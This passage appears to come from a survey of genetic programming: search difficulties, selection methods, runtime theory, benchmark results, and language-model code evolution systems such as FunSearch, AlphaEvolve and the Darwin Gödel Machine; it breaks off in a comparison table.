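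The same tree can therefore be fragile near the root and unresponsive further down, where most of its nodes are. These trees were badly bloated, which exaggerates the effect. In the smallest tree, 7.5% of the nodes were places where a disruption changed the output on at least one test case. In most trees with over 30,000 nodes, the figure was below 0.2%. But the loss of information does not depend on bloat, and Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021) argue in *Dissipative Polynomials* that deep changes in ordinary software typically have no visible effect either. Most variation in a very large tree is thus wasted in evolution. Langdon (2024) reports that improvement slows as trees become robust to crossover, and proposes building large systems from many shallow trees, so that most changes pass through only a few levels before they affect the score.

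### Misleading scores and flat ground

Even when edits change the score, a higher score may lead away from the solution. Researchers call such a landscape deceptive. A small example comes from the Boolean problems that Lissovoi and Oliveto survey. The target is true only when all ten inputs are true, and the programs combine inputs and negated inputs with AND. The program "input 1" is wrong on 511 of the 1,024 input combinations. Adding input 2 reduces the errors to 255, but adding "not input 2" reduces them to 257, which is nearly as good. Once a program contains both an input and its negation, it always returns false and is wrong on only one combination. Its score is then almost perfect, but repairing it means removing every negated input, and no removal improves the score until the last contradiction is gone. With many inputs, a search that adds such terms at random almost certainly gets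 stuck this way. Restating the goal to give more weight to the one missed combination does not help, because all the imperfect programs that contain every input once, negated or not, then have the same score.

In the even-parity problem, a program must return true when an even number of its inputs are true. The score cannot guide selection among programs that ignore at least one input, because they all score exactly half. For any such program, the test cases can be sorted into pairs that differ only in an ignored input. The program gives the same output for both members of a pair, but the correct answers differ, so it is right on exactly one of them. A program that correctly computes the parity of five inputs out of six therefore scores no higher than one that always returns true.

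### Selecting on one test case at a time

Part of the trouble comes from adding up the results on all test cases, which hides the fact that two programs with similar totals may succeed on different cases. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, avoids the total. *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) gives the procedure for choosing one parent:

1. Shuffle the test cases and start with the whole population.
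2. Take the next test case and keep only the candidates that do best on it.
3. Repeat step 2 until one candidate is left. If the test cases run out first, pick at random from those that remain.

Lexicase selection shuffles the test cases again for each new parent. The table below gives the errors of three programs on three test cases, and each program's chance of becoming a parent under lexicase selection and under tournaments between two different programs.

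| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total error | Lexicase | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

If case 1 comes first, A wins immediately, and if case 2 comes first, B does. If case 3 comes first, A and C tie, and the next case decides between them. A wins if it is case 1, and C wins if it is case 2. B has the worst total and would never win a tournament, but it is the only program that solves case 2. Lexicase selection keeps B as a parent, so the code that solves that case stays in the population.

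*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) recounts that lexicase selection did better than tournaments and other methods on two standard sets of program synthesis problems. The table also shows a weakness, since C is close to right on every case but rarely becomes a parent. When errors are continuous, almost any tiny difference decides a case, so regression work uses a variant that also keeps candidates close to the best. Lexicase selection can also require much more computation. With T test cases and N candidates, choosing N parents takes up to T × N² steps, against T × N for tournaments, according to *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017). For 100 test cases and 1,000 candidates, that is 100 million steps against 100,000. In *Lexicase Selection at Scale*, Ding, Helmuth and colleagues (2022) reduce the computation by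 evaluating candidates on only some of the cases.

In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) ask whether lexicase selection is worth the extra computation. On regression problems, they combined both tournament and lexicase selection with down-sampling, which scores each generation on a small sample of the test cases, in this study a tenth. Tournaments then did about as well as the regression variant of lexicase and ran much faster. Down-sampling also raised diversity under tournaments and largely stopped the bloat. Their data sets had no more than 240 points, and the result may not carry over to program synthesis, where the evidence for lexicase is strongest.

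### Searching for new behaviour

Novelty search responds to deception by ignoring the goal while it selects. It scores a candidate x by how much its behaviour differs from behaviour already seen:

novelty(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. Someone has to define what counts as behaviour and how to measure distance. The system still checks whether each candidate solves the task, but uses the result only to determine when to stop.

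Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared two ways of rewarding candidates on a simulated robot in a maze, a task that *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes as deceptive by design. Dead ends run close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores well on distance, while a robot on the right path may first have to move away from the goal. The candidates were small neural networks that steered the robot, rather than program trees. Goal-based search rewarded ending near the goal, and novelty search rewarded ending where no robot had ended before. On the easier map, both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and goal-based search needed 56,334. On the harder map, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and goal-based search in 3. Selecting parents at random succeeded in 4, so rewarding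 closeness to the goal did no better than random selection there.

Novelty search may fail if there are endlessly many new ways to behave and nearly all of them are useless. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the outer walls, so that a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100, and the goal-based search in 2. With the walls in place, describing behaviour in more detail, by recording the robot's position 200 times during each trial instead of once at the end, made no significant difference. Novelty search needs a task that limits what a candidate can do. It also benefits from a well-chosen description of behaviour, and describing a robot by where it ends up already reflects the task of getting somewhere.

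Selection can combine novelty with ordinary test cases. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) found that a hybrid of the two methods found solutions more slowly on average than lexicase selection, but kept finding them for longer.

### Islands and archives

Dividing the population into islands protects diversity without changing how candidates are scored. The system runs selection and variation separately on each island and occasionally copies a few good candidates to neighbouring islands, so each island can explore different programs for a while. Langdon, Poli and colleagues report that, for one problem, David Andre found by experiment that each island should send 2% of its candidates to four neighbours on a grid. The right rate is hard to know in advance. Too much migration makes the islands behave like one population, while too little leaves each as a small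 population that soon loses genetic material. Since all the islands use the same fitness function, a deceptive one leads the search away from the goal on all of them.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described in 2015, keeps an archive of good candidates that differ in kind. The user chooses a few features, such as a program's length and its running time, and divides their ranges into a grid of cells. After filling some cells with random candidates, the system repeats these steps:

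1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of the candidate in it.
2. Run the copy, and record its score and its features.
3. Put the copy in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score.

Each candidate competes only with others that have similar features, so a mediocre program with unusual features can survive and later lead to something better. One objection is that the grid of feature combinations grows quickly. With ten divisions per feature, two features make 100 cells but six make a million, and most evaluations then go into filling the grid. The features also have to separate the candidates that matter. If a program that could lead to a solution shares a cell with a higher-scoring dead end, the archive keeps only the dead end.

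### What runtime theory has proved

Experiments show that a method worked on certain problems. In runtime theory, researchers try to prove how the expected number of evaluations grows with the size of the problem. They call the search efficient if the number grows as a polynomial. If it grows exponentially, the search is hopeless on large cases. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Simple Genetic Programming On Two Problems* (Durrett, Neumann and O'Reilly, 2010) was the first such analysis of genetic programming. It used toy problems that score a tree by its structure, without running it. Most later work studies a search with one candidate and no crossover. Each step makes one mutated copy of the candidate and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well.

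Lissovoi and Oliveto report a proof that this search needs on the order of n log n evaluations to find the AND of n inputs, if AND is the only function, no inputs are negated, and every program is tested on all input combinations. A program that contains k of the n inputs is wrong on 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 combinations, so each new input roughly halves the errors, and the search never has to accept a worse score. For ten inputs, it takes fewer than 90 evaluations on average. If the target is parity and the only function is exclusive-or, every imperfect program is right on exactly half the combinations, and the search takes exponential time.

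Graph-based programs show the same divide. In *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions*, Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026) prove a polynomial bound for AND and an exponential one for exclusive-or. For AND with D nodes, the bound is of the order of nD⁵ evaluations if the search accepts only improvements, and nD⁴ if it also accepts equal scores. Changes that don't affect the score can rearrange a program so that a later change improves it.

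The same three researchers found a much larger difference on MAX. The best tree of depth D has n = 2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, and a one-candidate search on trees needs on the order of n log n evaluations. A graph can reuse results, so at depth 10 it needs only ten function nodes, while the tree has 2,047 nodes in all. Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max*, prove that the graph search needs at most on the order of (log n)⁹ evaluations, an exponential speedup. This result describes how the number of evaluations grows with n and does not predict the running time of small cases. With logarithms to base 2 and constant factors ignored, the bound drops below n log n only for trees of more than about ten trillion nodes, though the real search may be much faster than its bound. MAX also suits graphs unusually well, because its best tree repeats the same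 branch at every level.

These proofs for trees and graphs cover function sets of one or two operators and targets that a person could write down immediately. Lissovoi and Oliveto say that function sets able to express every Boolean function remain an open problem. They consider standard genetic programming, which uses a population and crossover, far harder to analyse.

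## What genetic programming achieved before language models

### Circuits and antennas

Theorists have proved genetic programming efficient only on toy problems, but engineers have applied it to real ones since the 1990s. Koza proposed eight criteria for judging the results and called a result "human-competitive" if it meets at least one. For example, it may duplicate or improve on a patented invention, or be new enough to patent today. It may equal a result that scientists accepted as new when it first appeared, or deserve publication however it was produced. It may also beat the best human solution to a long-standing problem, or compete successfully against people in a competition. Human-competitive results have had their own awards, the "Humies", since 2004, and McDermott and O'Reilly consider the awards a milestone for the field. In a 2010 review, Koza counted at least 76 human-competitive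 results from genetic programming.

Many of the results were electrical circuits. Koza's group started from a circuit with little more than a few wires, which each candidate program replaced with components and further connections. A simulator computed how the finished circuit responded to test signals, and the fitness function compared this response with the desired one. In this way the group evolved a ladder-shaped filter that matched one George Campbell had patented in 1917. The group's runs took 3.4 days on average, but the run that produced two patentable designs for industrial controllers took 28.8 days on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

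In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites with antennas designed by evolutionary search. In an early version of the search, each candidate was a program that constructed an antenna by extending, turning and branching a wire. A simulator then computed how well the antenna would work in the required directions. When NASA changed the planned orbit, the team changed the fitness function and had a new design in about a month.

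Koza's criteria apply only to the finished product, so they don't measure how much people contributed. Here people chose the components and supplied an accurate simulator. The simulator mattered a great deal because it could give a slightly better filter a slightly better score. Matching a patent from 1917 shows that the search can reach a design as good as an engineer's, but it doesn't show that anyone still needed the design.

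### Formulas from data

Genetic programming is still regularly used for symbolic regression. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes the SRBench benchmark as the field's standard. SRBench's first version compared 14 methods on more than 200 data sets, but critics objected that its overall rankings hid important differences between methods. Also, half of the problems without a known formula were variations on one family of artificial data sets.

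*Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) presents an updated version that tests 25 methods on 24 data sets, running each method 30 times per data set. Sixteen of the methods are evolutionary, and another combines genetic programming with a neural network. No method was best on every data set. Half of the data sets come from known laws or observed regularities. The one for Kepler's law of planetary motion has only six data points, and the one for Hubble's law of the expanding universe has only 32.

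Koza's system had to find the constants in a formula by chance, so a formula of the right form could score badly because its constants were wrong. Ten of the sixteen evolutionary methods now leave the constants to a numerical optimiser. For example, evolution might propose that y equals a constant times a power of x, and the optimiser then finds the best constant and exponent.

The benchmark shows that evolution is still a mainstream approach to symbolic regression, but not that it is the best one. Good performance on standard data sets also may not carry over to a particular science. Aldeia and colleagues cite a comparison of 12 methods on 28 problems from cosmology and particle astrophysics, in which most methods did poorly. Still, symbolic regression suits genetic programming unusually well, because the answer is usually short and contains no loops, and a formula that is nearly right gets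 a nearly perfect score.

### Programming exercises for beginners

Ordinary programs are harder to evolve. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) collects 29 exercises from an introductory textbook and a set of student assignments. The easiest is to write a program that adds two numbers. Others require a program that finds the median of three numbers, computes the Scrabble score of a string, or translates a string into pig Latin.

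The system receives between 25 and 200 test cases and no description of the task. A run succeeds if it produces a program that passes all of these cases and every case in a separate set, usually ten times as large. To keep users from picking only the primitives that a solution needs, Helmuth and Spector recommend including every instruction for the relevant data types. For most of the exercises, this gives around 100 primitives.

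Helmuth and Spector made 100 runs per exercise with PushGP, which evolves programs in the language Push. Each run had 1,000 candidates and lasted up to 300 generations. With tournament selection, 13 of the 29 exercises had at least one successful run. With lexicase selection, which considers the test cases one at a time, 22 did, but more than half of the exercises still had six successful runs or fewer. The simplest known solutions had between 4 and 52 instructions.

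*PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) reports that PushGP had by then solved 25 of the exercises, and that its average success rate had risen from 23 to 42 runs in 100. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) surveys 54 papers that used the suite. Only three exercises had no reported solution by any kind of genetic programming.

The survey also explains that exercises are easier when each step toward a solution makes more of the program's answers correct. For example, a program that finds the smallest of four numbers can first take the minimum of two, then include the third and then the fourth, getting more answers right each time. In the harder Checksum exercise, a program has to add up the character codes of a string, take the remainder after division by 64, add 32, and turn the result into a character. For the string "ProgSys",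 the sum is 727, the remainder is 23, adding 32 gives 55, and character 55 is "7". The evaluator checks only the final output, so a program that has computed 727 gets no credit for it, and later variation can easily destroy that progress. The median success rate on Checksum was zero, although one system reached 56%.

Success rates also depend heavily on the primitive set and the representation. On the task of checking whether one list is the reverse of another, stack-based systems such as PushGP had a median success rate near 100%, while grammar-based systems mostly failed. A built-in function for reversing lists would make the task simple for either kind of system, so a high score may be due more to the primitives than to the search.

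Helmuth and Kelly introduced the second suite to replace the first as methods improved. It has 25 harder exercises from coding websites and university courses, and leaves out any that PushGP solved in more than 60% of runs. PushGP solved 13 of the 25, with an average success rate of 10%. A generation took between 95 and 763 seconds on average, depending on the exercise, so a full run of 300 generations would take between about 8 and 64 hours.

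### The same exercises with a language model

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on a language model, appeared in the same year. In *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) gave it the written descriptions of the exercises and counted an exercise as solved if Copilot's first suggestion or any of up to ten alternatives was correct. Copilot solved 24 exercises from the first suite, while stack-based and grammar-based genetic programming each solved 25. On the second suite, Copilot solved 15 and genetic programming solved 17.

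The totals make the two methods look more alike than they were. Genetic programming got credit for an exercise if any run in any published paper had solved it. It solved six exercises in the second suite that Copilot did not, but fewer than 10% of its runs on them succeeded. Copilot answered within seconds and usually wrote readable code. Genetic programming also needs 100 or more examples with correct answers, and for a small task a programmer could write the function faster than that many examples.

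However, Copilot's training data probably included some of the exercises. When the experimenters typed only "Given a number of cents", Copilot completed the description of a similar coin problem and then wrote a program for it. But memorization can't explain all of its successes, because it also wrote a correct program for a version of Checksum with different numbers and extra steps.

The two methods had also received different information. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, therefore compared PushGP with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the second suite and varied what GPT-4o received. Given only 200 examples, PushGP solved 17 exercises and GPT-4o solved 15. GPT-4o solved 13 when given only the description and 18 when given both. The table shows how many of 100 attempts succeeded on six of the exercises. Each PushGP attempt was a run of 1,200 generations, and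 each GPT-4o attempt was a single answer.

| Exercise | PushGP | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is divisible by 3, 5 or both | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Divide each number by 3, round down, subtract 2, and add up the results | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Find the fewest US coins that make an amount | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Reverse every word of five or more letters | 0 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
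| Report a message's length, or that it is empty or too long | 56 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Compute the snow left after hours of snowfall and melting | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PushGP and GPT-4o together solved 23 of the 25 exercises, so PushGP found programs that GPT-4o missed. But with both kinds of information, GPT-4o succeeded at least 97 times out of 100 on ten exercises, while PushGP never succeeded more than 82 times out of 100 on any exercise. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models, so these results are poor evidence of whether PushGP would still add anything today.

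### Learning algorithms from basic operations

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve whole machine learning algorithms. Each candidate had one part that set up the memory, a second that made a prediction, and a third that adjusted the memory after receiving the correct answer. The full primitive set had 65 operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, mostly at the level of high-school mathematics, and included no ready-made machine learning methods. Each population began with empty programs, which were varied only by mutation because crossover had not helped in early trials.

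Random search found only about one acceptable program in ten million for fitting a straight-line relationship, even after the researchers had fixed the program length and removed all unnecessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones. In another experiment, small neural networks with random weights generated the data. If the data came from only one network, the winning program copied that network and its weights. With data from up to 100 networks, fixed weights no longer worked, and the search found a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard method for training one. This was not a discovery from scratch, because the researchers had still restricted the primitive set to operations that such networks need.

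The main experiments removed that restriction and evolved programs to sort small images into two classes. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of classes. The best one reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size images, against 82.2% for the network. It used several known techniques that the search had rediscovered, such as adding noise to the input, scaling each learning step to a standard size, and combining weights from different stages of training. When the researchers started from a working network and allowed only a short training time, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was longer.

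Each of the main experiments ran 10,000 processes for five days, each on its own processor core, which equals about 137 years of computing on a single core. At the reported speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second per core, each experiment would cover roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs. The search could not produce current methods, because the primitive set could not express some of the techniques they depend on, and because without loops or function calls the search had to discover each layer of a network separately.

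### Why evolution had not produced software

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy asks why evolutionary search has produced optimised designs but no substantial software. Yampolskiy found no example in the literature of a nontrivial program evolved from scratch without human help, counting a program as nontrivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. These conditions exclude systems such as GenProg, which repair bugs in existing code. One system said to write software automatically needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that prints "hi", and more than six million to produce one that prints "I love all humans".

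Later results mostly support this claim. The benchmark exercises are well below the one-hour threshold, yet genetic programming solved many of them only occasionally. AutoML-Zero came closest to a counterexample, but the neural network it rediscovered fits in about a dozen instructions.

Yampolskiy considers ten explanations and dismisses several, including the halting problem, because human programmers face them too. He settles on a lack of computing power. Biological evolution had the whole biosphere and billions of years, and no computer could come close to simulating a process on that scale.

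AutoML-Zero supports this explanation up to a point, because it needed an enormous search to find a short program. But on the first benchmark suite, changing the selection method raised the number of solved exercises from 13 to 22 without testing more programs. Extra computing power also helps very little when the score doesn't guide the search. PushGP had 136 primitives for Checksum, so each additional instruction multiplies the number of possible programs by more than 100. A computer a thousand times faster would let a blind search cover programs only one or two instructions longer.

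Yampolskiy gives less weight to poor fitness functions, since programmers also have to turn requirements into code. This comparison is not quite fair to genetic programming, because a programmer can read the requirements and divide the work into steps, while PushGP has only the scores. Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf doubt that even an experienced programmer could work out Checksum from examples alone. Having a description also helped GPT-4o, raising its success rate on the rounding exercise in the table from 2% to 100%.

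Another possibility is that software doesn't suit evolution, because no path of small improvements leads to a working program. Yampolskiy replies that the same reasoning would cast doubt on the accepted explanation of how species arose, because organisms are solutions to problems in much the same way as programs. That doesn't follow, because organisms and programs differ in how they store their instructions and how they change. The reversed-list exercise shows that two ways of writing programs can give very different results on the same task. The benchmarks are therefore evidence against particular combinations of representation, variation and scoring, not against evolving software in general.

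Work since 2023 supports this reading. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the changes, while an evaluator still scores the programs and selection still favours the better ones. These systems have improved substantial programs. Their success weakens the idea that software can't evolve, and Yampolskiy's most radical suggestion, that Darwin's account of evolution may be incomplete. It also suggests that evolving useful software takes far less computing power than the biosphere has. However, the language models were trained on a vast amount of human code, using a lot of computation, so these systems don't meet Yampolskiy's condition of starting from scratch. They also don't remove the difficulty with fitness functions, because someone still has to write an evaluator that distinguishes better programs from worse ones.

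## Program evolution with language models

Code evolution is evolutionary search in which a language model writes the new candidates. Its best-known system, AlphaEvolve, dates from May 2025.

### One turn of the loop

To start a run, the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. The first program can be very crude, for instance a function that always returns the same number. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows, which comes to this:

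1. Pick a parent from the archive, which stores earlier programs with their scores, and pick a few other programs as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores, and any background the user wants to add, such as equations or research papers.
3. Send the prompt to a language model, which answers with changes to the parent.
4. Apply the changes to make a new program.
5. Run the evaluator on the new program.
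6. Store the new program and its scores in the archive, and go back to step 1.

The archive combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island populations, so it holds good programs of different kinds. The model can take an idea from one of the inspiration programs and build it into the parent without a separate crossover step.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The prompt contains the current program, which classifies 86.2% of the images correctly, an earlier one that classified 79.6% correctly, and a request for a new idea. The model's response describes the network as small and proposes six blocks of layers instead of three, along with a training method that discourages large weights. For each change, the response includes the exact lines to remove and their replacements. The system swaps the text, trains the new network,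 and records how well it performs.

AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate program. To avoid wasting that time on bad programs, the user can order the tests from easiest to hardest, so that only candidates that do well on the easy ones go on to the rest.

### What the model changes

A language model has learned the grammar of ordinary programming languages, so it doesn't need a primitive set with closure. It can edit Python or a chip description directly, and its edits usually run. It can also make several changes that only work together, such as adding a setting in one place and using it in another. With random mutation, both changes would have to occur at once, or the first would have to survive while it was still useless.

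The model's proposals also reflect what programmers tend to do. Discouraging large weights is a standard remedy in machine learning, and the model proposes it because it appears many times in the training data. Random mutation is no more likely to make this change than any of an enormous number of others. Good programs are therefore much more common among the model's proposals than among all programs of the same length.

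Programs written from scratch still fail often on some tasks. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 8,000 programs from scratch for each of two geometry problems. For one problem 5,988 were valid, but for the other only 1,612 were. An edit has a better starting point because the parent program already runs.

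Language models produce better variations, but they are slow. A single call takes seconds or more, so code evolution works with thousands of candidates where AutoML-Zero used trillions. A model can also narrow the search by repeatedly proposing similar programs. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) sometimes got worse results from an expensive model alone than from a mixture that included cheaper ones. They suggest that the cheaper models' ideas were worse on average but more varied.

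### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) established the approach. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around the edges. FunSearch evolved a short function that gives every point a priority. A fixed program then built the set by adding points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions this produced a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

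Each FunSearch prompt contained earlier versions of the function, sorted by score, and the model wrote the next one. The models were small, and the search needed many attempts. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), one instance of a related problem took two million programs and cost $800 to $1,400 in computing.

FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to about 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language, and can optimize several scores at once. It also needs only thousands of model calls. Novikov and colleagues attribute part of the difference to stronger models and more informative prompts. AlphaEvolve also performs better with larger models, whereas FunSearch did not.

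### Evolving a program that searches

Suppose the task is to draw as many connections as possible among 50 points without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. The traditional method starts with a random graph and adds or removes one connection at a time. A computer can try millions of such changes in the time a language model takes to write one program, so the benefit of evolving programs here is not obvious.

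Georgiev and colleagues note that the best graphs are often highly regular, so a short program can describe them. A search among short programs may therefore skip the many irregular graphs on which the traditional method gets stuck. But the program search is slower, and this advantage isn't always enough to make up for that.

The second reason is that the evolved program can itself be a search, which Georgiev and colleagues call search mode. Each candidate gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can, and is scored on that construction. One slow model call then starts a fast computation that may examine millions of graphs.

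A new candidate program usually starts from the best construction found so far and is meant to improve it. Selection favours wide exploration early in a run and fine adjustments later. The final construction therefore often comes from a chain of programs, the last of which may be of little use from a random start. This is acceptable when the user wants only the construction, which anyone can check without understanding how the programs found it.

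### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The textbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating each 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of blocks, his method needs seven block multiplications, and each of those takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

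The saving grows with matrix size because the method also works on blocks. A 1,024×1,024 matrix can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks five times over, so the new method needs (48/49)⁵, or about 90%, of the multiplications that Strassen's needs. Earlier methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications for a single 4×4 product, but they cannot be applied to blocks in this way. The new method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and complex multiplications take more computation.

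The evolved program was again a search procedure. Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one term per multiplication. Each candidate program started from random terms and adjusted them by gradient training until their sum matched the table. Its score depended on the fewest terms it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator rounded the numbers in the terms to whole or half values to ensure the result was exact.

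AlphaEvolve began with a standard gradient-based program and reached its final version through 15 successive changes. These included adding random noise and a penalty that pulled the numbers towards whole and half values. The evolved programs improved the best known results for 14 matrix sizes, but for 3×3 matrices they only matched the known result of 23 multiplications.

### Sixty-seven problems

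Georgiev, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems across mathematics and reported both successes and failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several cases. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

On some problems, AlphaEvolve did not match the results in the literature. One was to find the smallest Nikodym set in a q×q grid with wraparound arithmetic. In a Nikodym set, every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q. For q near 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is fewer than 100,000 points instead of a million. When the researchers gave it the hint that q^(3/2) was possible, without saying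 how, its results improved immediately and eventually reached that number.

Hints from people generally made a large difference, and a user who knew the field always got much better results than one who did not. In a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of the touching pairs. The count stays the same as two cylinders move closer together, so it doesn't reward progress until they touch. Ordinary genetic programming also fails when the score stays flat in this way.

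Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that need only the right combination of standard ideas, which nobody had taken the time to find. They consider it the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. It also produces examples rather than general proofs, though an example can sometimes complete a proof. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find a 19-node network that fits into an existing proof about MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between groups. The improved proof shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 98.7% of the best possible result, down from the previous limit of 98.83%. AlphaEvolve also made the program that checks such networks 10,000 times faster, but the researchers confirmed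 the final network with the original program.

In March 2026, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds of five Ramsey numbers by one each, according to Znews' *Google gây sốc*. A Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest number of people that guarantees r mutual acquaintances or s mutual strangers. The old bounds had stood for six to 20 years.

### Evolved programs in use

Google's data centres use a formula that an early version of AlphaEvolve wrote. When a job arrives, the scheduler computes what share of each machine's free processing power the job would take (c) and what share of its free memory (m), and sends the job to the machine with the highest value of

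−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The last two terms add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes. On a machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.25 and the score is −2.5. On a machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, the shares are 0.5 and 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The scheduler picks the first machine, which keeps the second from running out of processors while it still has plenty of memory. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Engineers can read it and predict what it will do, which is one reason Google preferred it to a neural network.

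AlphaEvolve also sped up a central computation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's edits, so this is a small example of a system speeding up the training of the models it uses.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, reports that engineers regularly use it to design the company's AI chips. AlphaEvolve also reduced the extra data written for each storage request in Google's Spanner database by 20%, and improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google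 Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced that every Google Cloud customer could use the system from July 2026.

All these cases had an automatic way to measure the result and an existing program to improve. The gains are relative to that earlier program, so they don't show whether a simpler way of using the same language model would have done as well.

### An agent that edits its own code

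The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves the program that writes the edits. Each candidate is a coding agent, a program that calls a language model and gives it tools to read files, change them and run tests. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement, but it tests changes by trial instead of requiring a proof.

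In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive and is more likely to pick one with a high score or few offspring. It uses the agent's record of failed tasks to suggest an improvement, which the agent then makes to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The language model stayed the same throughout, but the evolved agents had, for example, better tools for viewing and editing files, and could make several attempts at a task and choose among them.

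Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent. Both did worse than the full system, so the gain came partly from agents getting better at making changes and partly from keeping older agents whose descendants later outperformed the leading ones.

### Comparisons with simple methods

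Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time. The results were clearly worse on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. But these were only two tasks, and AlphaEvolve's developers chose them.

In a broader comparison, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, 2026) tested ShinkaEvolve against two simple methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per method on each problem. They used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI designed to need few model calls, because AlphaEvolve's code is not public. The first simple method, independent sampling, generates fresh programs with the model and keeps the best. The second is sequential. It generates 20 programs, puts three that ran successfully into the next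 prompt, and continues for ten rounds before starting afresh. The three are chosen at random, regardless of score.

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The table shows six of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's results for reference. Higher is better except in the first row.

| Problem | Independent | Sequential | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
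|---|---|---|---|---|
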